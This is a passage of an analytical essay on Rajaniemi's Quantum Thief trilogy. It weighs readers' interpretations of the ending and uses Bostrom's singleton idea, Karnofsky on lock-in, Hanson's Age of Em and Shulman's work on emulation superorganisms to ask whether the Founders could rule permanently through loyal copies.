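As a second Spike is about to consume Saturn, Mieli uses the Jewel to move the zoku of Supra City into another universe. Pellegrini was right that Mieli could pass the test, but she uses the Jewel to save the Sobornost's enemies. By then Mieli has joined the Great Game Zoku and grown close to Zinda, whom the zoku seem to have created for that purpose, much as Pellegrini created Sydän.

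### Two readings of the ending

In Gwern's reading, everyone gets the universe they wanted. The zoku get one even better suited to games. The Sobornost stays behind in a classical universe, one without quantum effects, where it can pursue the Great Common Task and make sure nothing is ever lost again. A door opens for every copy of Jean, including those still in the Dilemma Prison, and readers never learn where it leads.

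TV Tropes contributors list the same events under "The Bad Guy Wins". Chen and the All-Defector are gone, but other Founders survive, and the zoku, the only power that could oppose them, have left. Earth and Mars have been destroyed, and Mieli rescues the zoku of Supra City. Anyone else still in the Solar System, such as the Oortians or refugees from the inner planets, would have to face the Founders without the zoku.

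The last scene, in which another Jean gets out of the prison, can support either reading. If the Jewel freed him, this is the door Gwern describes. But the contributors think Pellegrini may have freed him, as she did at the start of the trilogy. In that case, at least one pellegrini has survived and is recruiting again. Lewyland reread parts of the novels and looked up their references, but was still not certain what happens at the end.

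In both readings, the Founders remain and the zoku leave. Gwern's is more convincing for the zoku, and for any Founder who still believes in the Task, than for the gogols, who presumably stay behind with their owners. Mieli's wish does not seem to have freed them.

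## What have readers drawn from the Founders about lock-in and rule by a single power?

Readers of the trilogy have written far more about identity and slavery than about how long the Founders' rule might last. The ending raises that question because some Founders survive and their strongest rivals leave for another universe. Two terms from the study of humanity's long-term future are relevant, though hardly any reviewers seem to apply either to the Sobornost. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that it may last indefinitely.

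### What readers say

The reviewer for Orion's Arm comes closest to the idea of lock-in, writing that the Founders "seek to remove all uncertainty from the Universe". A universe with no uncertainty would presumably leave no chance of removing the Founders. But the reviewer mentions this aim only to explain why the Founders do not get along with the zoku, who build their civilisation on quantum uncertainty and change their minds and identities to suit the situation or on a whim.

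The blogger SelfAwarePatterns dislikes the Sobornost for a different reason, inferring from its reliance on gogols that much of humanity now exists only as slaves. This objection would apply equally if the Founders' rule were temporary.

Gwern writes about permanence mostly as a problem for the people who live forever. In this reading, Jean's real aim is to escape his own immortality after centuries of having to be himself. Gwern calls the trilogy the opposite of a heist story, because an escaping prisoner breaks out of a guarded place instead of into one, and the valuable thing he steals is himself. The Founders' fixed wants put them in a similar prison. Their subjects are presumably worse off, because they live under those wants without sharing them, but Gwern does not discuss this.

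Rajaniemi, who posts on social media as hannu (2024), wrote in March 2024 that Gwern's review had captured the trilogy's "emotional core" and might be his favourite of all time. When another reader said that the books had made them think about identity and purpose, he replied that this was "exactly the point". In a 2010 interview that Gwern quotes, he had said that the first book was about memory, the second would be about the stories people construct about themselves, and a third might be about how games let players become somebody else. His praise is good evidence that he meant the trilogy to be about identity, but it does not show that he was predicting how uploads would govern.

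### Rulers who can change

At least one reader has extended Gwern's account by comparing the Founders with what several researchers have said about very long lives.

Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, takes nearly the opposite view from the Founders. Critics of life extension sometimes object that anyone who lived long enough would turn into a different person, so the original would not really have survived. Sandberg agrees that he would change, but he does not mind becoming very different as long as he endorses every step.

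The reader who made the comparison has mixed feelings about this. They endorsed each step at the time, but they have changed so much since their youth that their younger self would be horrified. They would probably not agree in advance to another change that large.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, holds a view somewhere in between. He thinks that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they will have his relationships and carry on his projects. A Founder who thought this way could give up some desires, but might still cling to a project as large as the Great Common Task.

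These views matter for lock-in because the Founders have both fixed values and lasting power, and a ruler's power could be locked in even if their values changed. A ruler who changed in the way Sandberg describes might eventually free the gogols, or might become crueller, but would still be the ruler.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that people who can copy themselves may start to think of themselves as groups. He says belonging to something larger means a great deal to people, but in the past they rarely got to choose the group, and it did not always look after them. He wonders whether people could design large groups that are good for their members. The Sobornost is the kind of group he would want to avoid, since many of its members never agreed to join and cannot leave.

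Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of a society of copies. It describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", in which an employer can train one worker and copy it a million times. All the copies of one person form a clan. Most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members trust one another more than people today trust their families. Clans borrow money, bargain with employers and take part in politics as units. Strong central rulers also become more feasible, partly because a leader's mind can run faster than everyone else's and the leader can put short-lived copies in posts that require trust.

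The copyclans look much like this, but there are seven of them and they own their workforce. Hanson's clans get rich because employers want to hire them, and they must keep competing. He also expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage, whereas in the trilogy the Sobornost sponsors the thieves.

### Is the Sobornost a singleton?

For most of the trilogy, the Sobornost is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because the zoku still hold Saturn. The definition requires that the agency at the top be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

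It also has no single agency at the top. Bostrom allows that individuals who all came to accept basically the same values could together count as one agency. The Founders share the Great Common Task, but they still fight over who will complete it.

Each copyclan resembles a small singleton with the Prime at the top. *Xiao*, the engineered reverence for senior copies, protects the Prime against rebellion. It does not protect the Prime against a rival Founder, and it is unreliable even inside the clan if, as Lewyland reports, branches of the same Founder sometimes kill each other.

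Chen's plan for the Kaminari Jewel would have changed this. One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind that is enhanced until it is superintelligent and then takes over the world. The Founders have held back from that kind of enhancement, but control over the laws of physics would have served Chen just as well, by letting him rule out any rival in advance.

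The ending may produce a singleton without the Jewel. Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another, and the zoku of Supra City are now in a different universe. If the surviving Founders made peace and set up a common authority, they would only need to overcome whatever is left of the outer system. They could remain separate people, because a singleton can contain many agents with different goals.

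For the gogols this could be worse than the divided Sobornost. Bostrom lists several limits on the damage when one state goes bad. Other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, new technology may reach it from outside, and more successful societies may inspire reform. In the trilogy, the zoku provided much of this protection by fighting the Sobornost and by showing, through their way of life, that uploaded minds did not have to live as slaves. After the zoku leave, a gogol who escapes has few places to go.

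The novels also illustrate the main argument for a singleton, which is that it could end arms races and other conflicts that no participant can end alone. The factions have only a fragile agreement about Dragons, and Chen breaks it when he releases them on Earth. Earth and Mars are lost in a war between powers that can each destroy a planet and have no means of restraining one another.

Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies could stop every internal challenge. Karnofsky makes a related claim about digital people, who would exist as software. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he describes lock-in as the possibility that advanced AI could produce societies that hardly change for billions of years. He counts this among the weakest points in his case that this century may be the most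 important in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and that discussion relies on a physicist's informal notes because no in-depth technical report exists.

The trilogy is not much help with the timescale. The Sobornost lasts for centuries at least, and then its rulers go to war.

### Can copies solve the problem of loyalty?

A dictator usually depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order or join a coup. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how uploads could remove this dependence. His paper came out in the same year as *The Quantum Thief*.

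The government would first save one upload in a particular state. It would examine copies of that upload with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software until it clearly understood their loyalties. It would then copy the saved state billions of times to staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy. Experience might gradually change what a copy wanted, so the government would delete each one after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the same state. There could be one such official for each of the other residents.

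The plan is easier if the copies accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism", and he gives reasons to think some people would be suitable members. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody who believed this might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might regard it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Pellegrini's copies would be poor members because they avoid death where they can.

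Shulman thinks this method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The result depends on who chooses the saved state and what they want.

A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could soon replace the missing copies, so for it the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion. The sumanguru who puts his own copies in warheads fights much the same way.

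The novels mostly fit Shulman's account of the servants, since copies generally obey and the serious conflicts are between the original Founders. But the Founders seem to rely less on resetting their copies than on *xiao* and the Founder codes, and they let the copies live separate lives long enough to drift.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to the paper, Hanson argues that a system of short-lived copies of one mind would be slow to innovate, which might give a ruler a reason to put up with drift. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine that knowledge in a single mind. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The Founders' copies can synchronise their memories, which should reduce this problem, although the clans still specialise.

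Hanson also doubts that shared values could hold a whole civilisation together. In nature and in human organisations, values are more uniform within a single brain or firm than across a species or nation, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He expects copying to make organisations somewhat larger, but thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes at a lower cost. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them.

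The Sobornost partly fits this objection, since loyalty is strong inside a copyclan and weak between clans. But a clan of millions governing from a planet-sized computer is much more than a somewhat larger organisation. The gogols have no property rights, so they gain little from having seven possible owners instead of one.

Shulman proposes that rulers who distrust one another could sign a treaty and enforce it with joint inspection teams that include copies from each side. Regular resets and short, public messages would keep the inspectors from passing on secrets, but any team member could still raise the alarm. If enough superorganisms joined, the arrangement could grow into a global singleton.

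The Founders have roughly half of this system. Chen has observers on the other Founders' ships, but there is little sign that they have any on his. A fairer treaty might have prevented some of the earlier quarrels, but it would have been hard to keep once the Jewel was available, because the first Founder to use it successfully could have cancelled any agreement.

### Fiction as evidence

Anyone who treats the Founders as a guide to real power has to allow for the needs of a novel. Gwern recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected Vernor Vinge's proposal for a story about superhuman intelligence, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Rajaniemi used the Dragons to keep his characters human enough to write about. SelfAwarePatterns adds that a dark future offers a novelist more than a utopia does. The Strange Horizons reviewer thinks the first novel holds together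 because readers see the Sobornost's schemes through Jean's and Mieli's personal struggles.

A heist story needs rulers with grudges and former lovers, and defences that a clever thief can get past, but a real government of loyal copies might have none of these weaknesses.

Reimer values science fiction for its thought experiments about what could be, and quotes Isaac Asimov's view that it counters the assumption that present conditions are permanent. Nonfiction about uploads is also speculative. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg is unsure whether to call Hanson's book an economics textbook, future studies, speculative sociology or "science fiction without any characters". He expects most readers to disagree with large parts of it, and thinks the disagreements will be useful. Hanson at least starts from standard theories in economics, physics and computer science, so a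 critic can check where a conclusion comes from.

The same check is possible for parts of the trilogy. Shulman reached the idea of using copies as soldiers and officials by argument alone, so it does not depend on the plot. Hanson disputes how far this would go but accepts that copies of one worker would find it easier to share values. The war between the Founders depends on many details of the plot, including old personal grievances, a device that rewrites physics and Pellegrini's decision to release the All-Defector. The novels therefore give better reason to worry that a small group could rule through copies than to hope that the group would eventually fall apart.
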